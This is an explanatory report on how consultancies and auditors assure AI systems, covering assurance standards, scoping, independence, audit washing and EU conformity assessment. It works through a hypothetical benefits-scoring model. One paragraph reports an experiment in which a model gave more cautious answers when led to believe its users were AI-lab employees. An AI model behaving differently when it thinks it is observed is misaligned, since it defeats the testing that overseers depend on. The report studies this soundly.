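# Auditing AI systems in professional practice: what consultancy assurance methods test and what they miss

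## What a professional audit of an AI system is

In a professional audit of an AI system, an outside firm examines the system, or the organisation that runs it, for a fee and reports what it finds. Accounting firms, consultancies and small specialists sell these audits to banks, software companies, employers and public bodies.

A hypothetical agency pays benefits to 10,000 households and can afford to investigate 1,000 of them a year. It trains a statistical model on the results of past investigations. The model gives every household a score, and investigators visit the 1,000 households with the highest scores. After people question whether the model is fair, the agency pays a firm to examine it. The firm reads documents, interviews staff, runs some tests and delivers a report.

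The agency is the audited organisation, the firm is the auditor, and the households are the affected people. The intended users are the people for whom the firm writes the report and who may rely on it, perhaps the agency's board and the ministry above it. Most assurance work outside financial accounts follows *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The standard defines intended users as those the auditor expects to use the report. Where many people with different interests might read the report, the auditor may limit the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests", and may agree with the audited organisation who they are.

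The standard allows the households to be included. A law can name them as intended users, and a legislature can commission the audit in place of the agency. But the standard does not require their inclusion, and usually they are none of the other three parties, because they do not order the audit or carry it out, and the report is not written for them. When an auditor plans the lighter of the standard's two kinds of engagement, the auditor decides how much assurance is enough partly by considering how a wrong conclusion would affect the intended users. A wrong conclusion may embarrass a board, but it may also cost a household its income, and the standard's guidance on this point does not mention people in that household's position.

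### The working vocabulary

Assurance is an independent practitioner's stated conclusion, based on evidence, about whether something meets set criteria. An advisory engagement can involve much of the same reading and testing, but it ends in findings or recommendations, not a conclusion under assurance standards. The IAASB standard expressly excludes consulting. In everyday speech, people call both audits. EY's *AI assessments*, a 2025 paper produced with two accountancy bodies, notes that people also apply the word to bias checks, legal conformity checks and even investigative journalism.

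Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges, and the choice of criteria can change the result. The IAASB standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction and another by repeat purchases within three months. The two companies could get different answers about the same customers. Similarly, the benefits agency could judge fair use of the model by whether a member of staff reviews every score before a visit, or by whether households with correct claims face the same chance of a visit in every district. It could easily meet the first criterion and fail the second.

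The scope of an audit is the set of systems, periods, risks and questions it covers. If the scope includes the model but not the suspension of payments that follows a high score, the auditor has no reason to look at the suspensions.

A control is a measure an organisation takes to prevent, detect or correct a risk, such as requiring a manager to approve every change to the model. An outcome test examines what the system did to people. The two are easy to confuse because an organisation's own bias test is a control. An auditor who confirms that the agency ran its yearly bias test, and that someone signed the result, has tested a control. To carry out an outcome test, the auditor would use the agency's records to work out which households got a visit for no good reason.

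### AI in financial audits, and the evaluation of models

Accounting firms also use AI as a tool in ordinary financial audits, where the auditor examines a company's accounts rather than an AI system. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, into the software behind its 160,000 audit engagements. Deloitte (2026) followed in June with a network of agents for its nearly 85,000 audit and assurance staff. In the same announcement, EY also mentions a separate group of services for clients who want assurance over their own AI.

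Financial audits and AI audits overlap when a company's AI produces forecasts and classifications that end up in its accounts. According to KPMG's *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026), the auditor then has to examine the data, the models and the controls as well as the accounts. This is an audit of AI, though its purpose is to protect readers of the accounts.

In a laboratory evaluation, researchers test a model to learn what it can do and how it behaves, often before any customer has used it. An audit of the benefits agency instead examines one use of a model by one organisation, including the staff, rules and letters that surround the model.

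That border has become less clear in 2026. In September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired the consultancy Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will also assess how the company operates and whether it keeps its safety commitments. This is closer to an auditor's job. No standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

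### From company accounts to trained models

The word "audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, because the first auditors listened to spoken accounts. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates the modern practice to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited financial statements. Shareholders had handed their money to professional managers and needed a way to hold them to account. Auditors examined records of past transactions. From the 1980s they moved towards risk-based work, which also examined an organisation's processes for managing risk, and clients came to expect advice on improving those processes. Auditors were therefore testing controls and selling advice alongside the tests before AI auditing began.

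IT audit extended auditing to the computer systems that produce financial records. An auditor who wants to rely on a figure in a ledger needs to know who can alter the program behind it and whether data pass intact from one system to the next. EY still presents its IT audit service as groundwork for the audit of financial reporting. Assurance also spread to subjects beyond a company's own accounts. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard, refers to companion standards on greenhouse gas statements and on controls at service organisations, which are outside firms that handle work for others.

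An audit of an AI system adds the trained model and its training data to what auditors already examine. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) sorts the parts of an AI system by how well existing audit methods cover them. Those methods are enough for operating systems and databases. Auditors can examine the organisation's internal controls much as they would elsewhere, though existing frameworks alone do not settle every issue. The model and its training data are harder to audit. In a conventional benefits program, the auditor can read the rule that sets a payment, recalculate a few cases by hand and be fairly confident about the rest. When a trained model ranks households, nobody has written down the rule it uses, so a few correct cases are weak evidence about the others.

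A second tradition of auditing comes from social science rather than accounting. Social scientists have run audit studies since the 1950s, often to detect discrimination. In the best-known example, which Mökander describes, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés that differed only in the names. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with black-sounding names. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru later ran a comparable test on software that classifies faces by gender, and found it markedly more accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women.

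Studies of this kind start with the people affected by a system, and the researchers are often adversarial, aiming to expose an injustice. By contrast, Mökander, following the accounting scholar Michael Power, holds that a commercial audit mainly produces comfort. That judgement is rather harsh, since auditors do sometimes uncover fraud. Still, commercial AI auditing comes mostly from accounting, and its methods are strongest where accountants already had experience, in checking an organisation's records and controls.

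### The market in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market and estimates its 2024 output at about £1.01 billion. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market, and much of the rest is developers checking their own products. The roadmap also reports that the quality of what is on sale is unclear and that assurance providers struggle to get the information they need from the companies they examine. A consortium is meant to turn AI assurance into a profession, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026) names BCS, the British professional body for IT, as the lead on that task.

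The best-known sellers of AI audits are the Big Four accounting networks: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. At the start of June 2025, their AI assurance services were still largely planned. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) reported that Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing services and hoped to repeat the profits they had made from assuring companies' environmental and social data. Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in the UK, told Kissin that none of the four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model. Models change as they take in data and do not always respond the same way to the same situation, and a firm that vouched for a model could face large liabilities if the model failed.

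PwC's American firm launched its service the next day. In its announcement, PwC (2025) offers an independent view of the "integrity, robustness and fairness" of clients' systems, along with reviews of governance, data and monitoring, and lists the public among those who want confidence in AI. It does not specify which of these services end in a formal assurance conclusion. Seven weeks later, PwC UK (2025) specified that its formal assurance, under professional standards such as the IAASB's, covers a client's "relevant AI controls". It lists tests of a system's accuracy and fairness under advisory services.

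That division fits Morgan's caution. A firm that followed it could give the agency a formal conclusion that its controls work, but the firm would report its test of whether the model treats districts alike as advice. The agency would not have to show that advice to anyone, including the households in the example.

The other announcements mix the ingredients differently:

- PwC Canada (2026) sells certification against ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.
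- KPMG added AI assurance to its existing services in September 2025, and Bramwell (2025), in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, mentions frameworks for monitoring the behaviour of AI agents. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, the firm also offers validation of models and independent verification against established frameworks, among them SOC, a family of accountants' reports on controls at service providers.
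- Deloitte (2026) expanded its services in August. They run from designing a client's governance and controls to validating models and preparing for SOC reports, a range that raises questions of independence.

All of this is evidence of what the firms offer. Press releases cannot establish how well any of it works.

Specialist firms compete with them. BABL AI sells what it calls a criterion audit, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which its staff helped write, models the method partly on financial auditing. The audit is supposed to assure stakeholders that an organisation can govern its algorithms to limit harm. BSI, the British standards body, goes further into the technology by testing algorithms, models and datasets. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies AI products. Its customers include KPMG, a Big Four firm, which announced in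 August that one of its own AI tools had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests (KPMG, 2026).

Non-profit groups also audit AI systems, mainly the most advanced general-purpose models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which one of these groups, Transluce, gave a model the same tasks but varied who it was led to believe it was talking to. Its answers tended to be more cautious when the supposed users were employees of AI laboratories. The effect was small on average, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that a model will behave the same way in use as it does in testing.

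Clients buy AI assurance for several reasons. Some want to show a regulator that they comply with the law, and some want to check the AI they get from suppliers. PwC UK's Marc Bena says that companies build trial versions of AI products and then hesitate to deploy them, and that independent assurance can give them the confidence to go ahead. KPMG similarly advises finance leaders to treat assurance as a way to move faster. A client that wants to move faster still wants to know about faults that could lead to a lawsuit or a scandal. It has much less reason to pay auditors to look for harm to people who are unlikely to sue, or even to find out that a model selected them.

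### Management, technical behaviour and effects on people

An audit can examine how an organisation manages its AI, how the system behaves technically, or how it affects people. Published classifications differ slightly. Mökander separates process-oriented audits of a provider's governance from technology-oriented audits of a system's outputs for different inputs, and wants future audits to combine the two and track effects on users and society over time. EY's *AI assessments* distinguishes assessments of governance, conformity with rules, and performance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also sorts audits by the baseline they use (legal, ethical or technical) and notes that one audit can include all three.

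The law can determine what an audit examines. According to EY's comparison of public frameworks, conformity assessments under the European Union's AI Act focus on quality management and technical documentation. New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires calculating how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

Invented figures for the benefits agency show how much the answers can differ. Suppose first that the auditor examines how the agency manages the model. The agency has a written policy, a named person responsible for the model, signed approvals for every change and a completed bias test for each year. The auditor correctly reaches a favourable conclusion.

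Suppose next that the auditor examines technical behaviour. In 1,000 visits, inspectors would find errors in about 100 households picked at random, compared with 300 of those the model scores highest. The auditor concludes that the model finds errors at three times the rate of random selection, which is also correct.

The same 1,000 visits also produced 700 false positives, people the system flagged although nothing was wrong. Suppose that 420 of the 700 live in districts with only a quarter of all households, and that the agency stopped payments to many of them while it investigated. An auditor testing controls or measuring accuracy could miss this unless someone broke the errors down by district and asked what happened after a household was flagged. The count would not explain why the errors are concentrated there. The model may have learned from past investigators who focused on those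 districts, or claims there may look suspicious because they are more complicated. To find out, the auditor would have to examine the training data and talk to the people who chose it.

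## Agreeing what kind of assurance will be given

The hypothetical benefits agency asks a firm to "tell us our benefits model is fair". Before the firm tests anything, they must agree what kind of answer it will give. The firm could express an opinion, or state only that it noticed nothing wrong. It could carry out a list of calculations and leave the agency to interpret the results. It could also certify the way the agency manages AI, or give private advice. They record their choice in an engagement letter, the written agreement that sets the terms of the work. This letter largely determines how thoroughly the firm will investigate and who will read the result.

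### Turning "fair" into something an auditor can test

Under ISAE 3000 (Revised), the IAASB's assurance standard, an auditor can accept work as assurance only if certain conditions are met. The criteria must be suitable, which rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "Fair" on its own is too vague, because two competent auditors could study the same records and disagree. The auditor must also expect to get the necessary evidence, and the engagement must have a "rational purpose". To judge that purpose, the auditor can consider what the client wants to leave out and why, and whether the client means to use the auditor's name improperly. If a condition is not met and the client will not fix it, the auditor must refuse the work as assurance unless a law requires it. An auditor who accepts the work because of such a law cannot claim to have followed the standard.

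Suppose the two sides settle on a narrower question. Last year's 700 false positives come to 70 per 1,000 households, and the agency signs a statement that no district had more than one and a half times that rate, or 105 per 1,000. An auditor can test this statement, although fairness could mean many other things.

The statement is false. The agency has 40 districts of equal size, and ten of them account for 420 of the 700 visits. Those ten contain 2,500 households, so they had 168 visits per 1,000 households. The other 30 districts averaged 37.

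Under ISAE 3000, this is an attestation engagement, because the agency makes the statement and the auditor checks it. In a direct engagement, the auditor would measure the rates and present them with the assurance report. The table gives invented examples of what the firm might write at the end of each kind of work.

| Kind of engagement | What the firm might write | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
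| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, the agency's statement is not fairly stated. Ten districts had rates well above 105 per 1,000." | The intended users, here the agency's board and the ministry |
| Limited assurance | "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the agency's statement is materially wrong." | The same intended users |
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We recalculated the rate for each district from the visit records. It was above 105 in ten districts. We express no opinion." | The agency and any other users it names |
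| Certification of a management system | "The agency's system for managing AI conforms to the standard." | The agency, which can show the certificate to anyone |
| Advisory work | "Visits that find nothing wrong cluster in ten districts. We recommend a review of the training data." | Usually the agency alone |

### Reasonable and limited assurance

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to "an acceptably low level". The risk is almost never zero, because auditors test samples, controls have limits and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The auditor has to work out where the agency's statement could be wrong and design tests to match. The auditor also has to examine the controls over how the agency produced its figures, and asking staff whether those controls exist is not enough. An auditor who plans to rely on a control must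 also test whether it worked as designed throughout the period, known as its operating effectiveness. For this agency, the auditor might compare inspectors' original notes with the database, check which district each household lives in and recalculate the rates.

The conclusion takes a positive form, beginning with words such as "In our opinion". The standard's sample wording for a favourable opinion is that a client's statement is, "in all material respects, fairly stated". "Material" means important enough to affect readers' decisions, and "fairly stated" is accounting language for accurate enough. A hurried reader, or someone drafting the agency's press release, could easily take "fairly stated" to mean that the model is fair.

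In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor accepts a higher risk of error than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The auditor may rely more on interviews and broad comparisons, examine fewer items and do little or no testing of controls. The work must still produce a "meaningful" level of assurance, which the standard defines as raising users' confidence by more than an inconsequential amount. Limited assurance can fall anywhere between that minimum and just below reasonable assurance, so two limited assurance reports may rest on very different amounts of work. The report must therefore summarise the procedures and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

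The limited assurance conclusion in the table is wrong, but the firm could reach it honestly. Suppose the auditor picks five of the 40 districts at random, recalculates their rates from the original records and asks staff how they produced the other 35 figures. The chance that all five come from the 30 unaffected districts is about 22%. With a sample of 15 districts, the chance of missing all ten affected ones falls to about 0.4%. The standard sets no sample sizes, so auditors use professional judgement to decide how much to check. It also says that they cannot ordinarily express the level of assurance as a number.

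Two rules limit how far a client can exploit limited assurance. If the auditor finds something that suggests the statement is materially wrong, such as a file of complaints from one district, the auditor must investigate until the matter is settled. The auditor also cannot switch from reasonable to limited assurance partway through just because there is too little evidence for reasonable assurance. But neither rule prevents the agency from asking for limited assurance at the start, when it probably knows more about its weaknesses than the auditor does.

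At either level, the auditor can give a modified conclusion. A qualified conclusion accepts the statement "except for" a particular problem. An adverse conclusion, like the first one in the table, rejects the statement because the problem is both material and pervasive. If the agency withholds the inspectors' notes and no other evidence is sufficient, the auditor may have to withdraw or give a disclaimer of conclusion, which means declining to reach one. A conclusion about a process usually covers only the period examined, so an opinion on last year's controls would give no assurance about how they will work after the agency retrains its model in January.

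The auditor normally addresses the report to whoever commissioned it and may restrict its distribution to named users. A household that reads an unrestricted report online does not necessarily have a claim against the auditor. Under ISAE 3000's guidance, the absence of a restriction does not itself create a legal duty to a reader. Whether the auditor owes a duty depends on the circumstances and the country's law.

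### Agreed-upon procedures

The agency could instead pay the firm to carry out specified checks and report the results without a conclusion. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) sets the rules for this. The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit its purpose, and readers draw their own conclusions from the findings. Findings must be factual enough that another practitioner following the same steps would get equivalent results.

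This affects the language of the report. "Recalculate", "compare" and "inspect" are usually acceptable descriptions of what the firm did. Words such as "certify", "verify" and "significant" may mislead, because they imply an opinion or mean different things to different readers. The report must also state that the firm does not vouch for the choice of procedures and that further procedures might have revealed other matters.

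For the households, this could be the most informative of the five options. The report would state the rates for all 40 districts, without a phrase like "in all material respects". But the firm calculates only what is on the agreed list. If the agency asks for rates by age and sex but not by district, the report will be accurate but won't show the problem. In an assurance engagement, by contrast, the auditor is responsible for deciding which procedures are necessary.

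The firm must turn the work down if it knows of facts that make the procedures inappropriate. The IAASB's guidance gives the example of procedures selected to bias the readers' decisions. This protects the households only if the firm notices the problem. The standard also allows other intended users to help agree the procedures, which may be a better safeguard. An organisation of benefit claimants could take part if the agency accepted it as a user of the report, and it would probably ask about districts.

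### Certification and advice

A management system certificate concerns the organisation. The certifier checks whether the agency has the policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting mistakes that a standard such as ISO 42001 requires. Certifiers typically read the documents first, then interview staff and sample records, and return periodically while the certificate is valid. The agency can publish the certificate on its website.

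A good management system makes it more likely that someone will notice the rate in the ten districts. But an agency could hold a valid certificate while that rate was 168 per 1,000, because the certifier reaches no conclusion about how the model treats households. Whether an agency manages its AI systematically is a different question from the one the agency asked.

In advisory work, the client and the firm can agree on almost any terms. ISAE 3000's guidance describes consulting as fact-finding, defining problems, weighing alternatives and making recommendations, generally for the client's use and benefit only. The standard sets no minimum level of evidence for this work. This freedom is useful because advisers can investigate why the visits cluster in ten districts, propose changes to the model and help make them. An auditor who only gives an opinion on the agency's statement doesn't need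 to do any of this.

A service that meets ISAE 3000's definition of assurance counts as assurance, even if the firm calls it "consulting". The standard makes a narrow exception for wording that is incidental to other work and goes only to named users who have agreed in writing that it is not assurance. Advice with "assurance" or "audit" in its title is still advice, and firms often attach a disclaimer to make this clear, as Deloitte did in its review of automated welfare penalties in Australia. ISAE 3000 also warns against vague phrases such as "by reference to ISAE 3000", which may suggest that the auditor followed the whole standard.

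### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In commercial audits, the agency customarily chooses the firm, negotiates the scope and pays the fee, but it doesn't have to work this way. In the public sector, a law can appoint the auditor, grant access to the agency's records, and require the auditor to report to a minister, the legislature or the public if the agency tries to restrict the work. An auditor with those powers can get evidence without relying on the agency's goodwill.

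Whoever pays, an assurance auditor has to be independent. The standard relies on the ethics code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), or on rules at least as demanding. The code covers both independence of mind and independence in appearance, and it groups the threats under five headings. All five could arise at the benefits agency:

- Self-interest: the firm hopes to win next year's contract.
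- Self-review: the firm checks a model that its own consultants helped to design.
- Advocacy: the firm has promoted the agency's position in public.
- Familiarity: the same partner has worked with the same managers for years.
- Intimidation: the agency hints that it will replace the firm if the conclusion is unfavourable.

The firm must judge how serious each threat is and reduce it to an acceptable level, meaning one at which a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the firm had kept to the code's principles. The code also addresses the sale of other services to assurance clients, which is where a range of services as wide as Deloitte's causes difficulty. A firm could design controls for one client and give assurance to another without trouble, but if it does both for the same client, it may end up examining its own work.

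The protection is weaker outside assurance. The IESBA code has no independence requirements for agreed-upon procedures, although the practitioner must still be objective and laws or contracts may require more. So under the code, a firm that had advised on the agency's model could also recalculate the visit rates. The firm would then have to state in its report that no independence requirements applied.

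Accounting firms also need specialists for this work, since few accountants can analyse a trained model. The auditor has to assess an expert's competence and objectivity, and for an outside expert this includes asking about interests and relationships. The auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has amended several standards, including ISAE 3000, to fit new ethics rules on external experts. The changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

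Firms also try to limit their liability for mistakes. They can name a small group of users for the report, restrict its distribution and cap damages in the contract. They may refuse to do an audit without such limits, given how wary of liability the Big Four were in 2025. But the limits also give a firm less to lose from a wrong conclusion, especially one that harms people outside the contract.

### Audit washing

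Critics use the term "audit washing" for false reassurance from a weak audit. This can happen even if everything in the audit is true. For example, the benefits agency could obtain a management certificate, or a table of visit rates by age, and then announce that independent auditors had examined its model, which the public would take to mean that the model is fair.

The critics' main argument is about incentives. The organisation being examined chooses the question, the firm and often the readers, and the firm wants to be hired again. A well-known example from financial auditing is Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, which audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after its accounts proved badly misleading. The case shows that a large firm with professional standards and an ethics code can miss or tolerate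 serious misstatement, though it does not prove that consulting fees caused the audit to fail.

The standards themselves contain some evidence for the critics. ISAE 3000's guidance suggests that an auditor asked to report on a few successful programs should consider whether the client has more significant programs with less favourable results. This guidance and the IAASB's warning about biased procedures suggest that the profession sees selective auditing as a realistic danger, but they don't show how common it is.

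Secrecy adds to the problem. *Can AI be Auditable?* reports that outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent, partly because the results rarely leave the company. It expects external audits to do better. This seems reasonable for a published assurance report, but much less so for advisory work that only the client sees. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that accountability needs a forum that can demand information, discuss it and impose sanctions. An audit can supply the information, but a household that never sees the report cannot question it or act on it.

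The profession replies that auditors work under rules that most of their critics do not have to follow. Auditors must plan with scepticism, consider evidence that contradicts the client's statement and document how they dealt with it. A named partner takes responsibility for the engagement. The firm needs a quality control system that monitors its work, and for some engagements a reviewer evaluates the main judgements before the partner dates the report. A firm also depends on its reputation. The Big Four's caution in 2025 is modest evidence that reputation matters, since they could have sold bigger promises about AI models but held back.

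These safeguards are serious, but they have gaps where AI is concerned. ISAE 3000 requires the separate quality review only if a law requires it or the firm has decided it is necessary, so an audit of a benefits model may not get one. The evidence on reputation is mixed. Andersen gave up auditing public companies in 2002, which shows that scandal can destroy a firm, but the prospect of ruin had not prevented the scandal. The failure also became public because Enron went bankrupt and its investors lost their money. A household is unlikely to connect a pointless visit with an audit, and the firm's reputation won't suffer if nobody makes that connection.

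### When EU law requires an outside assessor

The European Union's AI Act limits the client's choice of assurance. The provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before the system enters the market or goes into service. The provider is broadly the organisation that develops the system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. For most systems that make decisions about people, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

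White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the areas in which the Act treats stand-alone systems as high-risk: biometrics (such as face recognition), critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. According to the rule on conformity assessment, which the European Commission has put online as *Article 43*, providers in all of these areas except biometrics assess their own systems, including software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets into a university. The hypothetical benefits agency trained its own model, so if it were in the EU, it would probably be the provider and would assess its own system.

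Under the procedure in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines the technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks the design and development process. It then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim. The procedure is not assurance under ISAE 3000, because no independent practitioner reaches a conclusion.

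Biometric systems are the exception. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards written to fit the law) may either assess its own system or use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU member state. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it generally has to use a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then monitors the management system. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

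AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the procedure in that product's law. Some product laws require an outside assessor and others let the manufacturer choose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Where a product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

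The Omnibus also postponed these duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. A provider that lawfully brings a system into use before the relevant date can keep supplying the same model without additional certification, as long as the design does not change significantly.

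The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring, education, welfare and the other areas where providers now assess themselves. When it does, it must consider how well self-assessment has protected people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

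## Setting the scope of the audit

The engagement letter also has to state what the firm will examine. The benefits agency and the firm have to agree on which system and version to audit, where that system ends, what period the audit covers and which risks it examines. The budget won't cover every risk, so somebody has to decide whose concerns come first.

### From the model to the household

A client normally proposes which system and version to audit, because it knows what it runs. Suppose the agency retrained its model in January. An audit of the new version would help it decide whether to keep using that version, but inspectors have made few visits based on the new scores. The old version has a full year of results, and the agency used its scores to send inspectors to the ten districts. An agency that had a bad year has a reason to offer only the new version. Auditing both costs more,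 but the auditor could then see whether retraining helped.

The boundary of the system is harder to settle. The narrowest boundary includes only the model and its data. A wider one also includes the inspectors who act on the scores, the staff who stop payments and the office that hears appeals. Suppose the agency stopped payments for an average of five weeks to 200 of the 700 households where its visits found nothing wrong, and 20 of those 200 appealed. An auditor could count 700 false positives from the scores and visit results without learning that anyone had lost money. The appeals office would have a record of 20 complaints. Only the payment records would show all 200 interruptions.

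The firm can propose a boundary, but it needs the client's consent to see payment records. A narrow boundary is practical because data scientists can test a model quickly and repeat the test, and the team that built it can fix what they find. Sometimes the client cannot offer a wider one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca in which outside partners had supplied data and models, which limited what the company and its auditors could examine. The argument for a wide boundary is that the stopped payment harms a household whatever its score was.

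Research on AI audits tends to have a narrow scope. Davis and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that about 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% the full system. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that look at how a system's parts fit together or how the system fits its surroundings. Of these, only about half included the setting in which people use the system, and 7% assessed who has authority over its decisions. Most of the 58 propose a method without applying it, so the figures describe what researchers recommend more than what firms do. One team in the review described its work as an audit of systems that classify melanoma, a skin cancer, but used only model-level measures such as sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects.

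The client and the firm usually agree on the period the audit covers, unless a law fixes it. A short, recent period costs less to audit, and its records are likely to be complete. But harm can take time to appear in the records. A household that inspectors visit in November may win its appeal in March, so an audit period that ends in December would include the visit and miss the reversal. A longer period catches more of these cases, but it may span several versions of the model, and the auditor then has to separate the results for each version.

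Risks could include a data leak, a breach of the law, missed fraud, pointless visits and lost income. Assurance auditors judge materiality by what would affect the intended users' decisions, so a serious harm can look small. If each household receives €250 a week, the agency pays out €130 million a year. Five lost weeks for 200 households come to €250,000, about 0.2% of the total. Each of those households went without €1,250, but an auditor who judged importance by money alone could reasonably ignore the loss.

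An auditor can test each risk properly if the list is short, but a long list may lead to only a few shallow questions about each. Which risks make the list therefore depends heavily on who ranks them. A board might put a data leak first because it would make the news, while a household would probably put the loss of its income first.

### How auditors at one Dutch firm chose their questions

There is little published evidence on how commercial auditors make these choices. For *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono (2023) interviewed three AI auditors at one Big Four firm in the Netherlands, where Sewandono was an intern. One had five years of relevant experience and the others had two. Each had worked on roughly three AI assurance jobs. They knew the most about the subject at the firm, but three people from one firm are too small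 a sample to represent the profession.

According to the auditors, clients mostly wanted to protect their reputation and reassure managers, partners and others with a stake in the system. One client had received bad press in the United States and wanted to avoid a similar incident in Europe. Public bodies wanted to anticipate questions about their algorithms. One auditor said that a public body would be "basically done for" if journalists or regulators discovered that its algorithm discriminated.

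The auditors began with the relevant laws and the risks of the client's sector, and two described agreeing themes with the client. They then collected questions from published frameworks, asked the client for evidence on each question and wrote up the findings. One said that they take the frameworks and "just shove them together". Another said that they barely looked at code, because the field was not mature enough to demand it. If a client objected that a finding did not matter to it, the auditors typically kept the finding in the report but lowered its priority.

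Two of the three said that scoping gave them little trouble, but they also told Sewandono that they struggled to decide which questions were relevant to a particular client, which is a large part of scoping. The published lists explain the difficulty. Sewandono found fourteen frameworks with a total of 595 questions, ranging from seven to 135 per framework. Frameworks from auditing and regulatory bodies averaged 75 questions, compared with 19 for academic frameworks and 16 for those from AI developers.

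Sewandono sorted the questions under seven principles from a European Union expert group and removed repetitions within each. The merged list still had 245 entries, because the auditors wanted a question to appear under every principle it concerned. It had 80 questions on technical robustness and safety, about six times as many as the 13 on the well-being of society and the environment. Another 33 dealt with diversity, discrimination and fairness.

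To choose among them, Sewandono borrowed from sustainability reporting. Companies that report on their environmental and social record also face too many topics and people who disagree about them, so they carry out a materiality assessment, a structured way to find out which topics matter most and to whom. In Sewandono's version, the auditor:

1. learns about the client, its sector, the purpose of the system and how far its development has got;
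2. chooses a perspective, such as the client's business, society or the environment;
3. identifies people who can speak from that perspective and asks them to rank the seven principles;
4. selects the highest-ranking principles and takes the questions under them from the merged list;
5. adapts those questions to the system and drops any that do not apply.

An early draft left part of this work to the client. One of the interviewed auditors thought the auditor should do it because auditors have more experience. Sewandono adds that a client could otherwise limit the audit to its known strengths. The method still gives the auditor a lot of power at the second step. If the auditor of the benefits agency chose the business perspective, the audit would not require consulting any households.

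### Twenty people and a camera system

Sewandono tried the method on Public Eye, which the city of Amsterdam uses to count people in busy places. The software finds heads in camera images and sends the total to crowd managers, who can act before a place becomes dangerously full. At one of its four locations, the Marineterrein, the public can also see the totals online. The city would take part only if a contract let it approve the findings. Sewandono therefore worked from public documents and stopped after writing a list of questions, so nobody answered them.

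The thesis lists nine groups with a stake in Public Eye, from its developers to the crowd managers. Sewandono chose the perspective of the people in front of the cameras, partly because they were easy to reach, and spent one afternoon at the Marineterrein, where twenty people agreed to an interview. Fifteen were occasional visitors, and five came often because they worked or lived nearby. Sewandono first asked what they would want an independent expert to check, then handed them cards with the seven principles. They ranked the cards by how much checking each principle would improve their trust in the system.

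Both groups ranked privacy first or second, along with transparency. Fairness completed the top three overall. Sewandono stopped at three because two topics seemed too shallow a scope and four too broad. The result was a list of 76 questions:

| Topic | Questions | Example, in shortened form |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 22 | Has anyone assessed whether the system needs personal data? |
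| Transparency | 21 | Can people object to being subject to Public Eye? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 33 | Does Public Eye display undesirable bias? |

These are all the questions the merged list contains under the three topics. Because Public Eye was already in full use, Sewandono found little to adjust. The method therefore narrowed the list by topic but hardly sorted the questions within each topic, which was the auditors' original complaint. Many of the 33 fairness questions also ask about definitions, policies and records. The example in the table is unusual because it asks directly what the system does.

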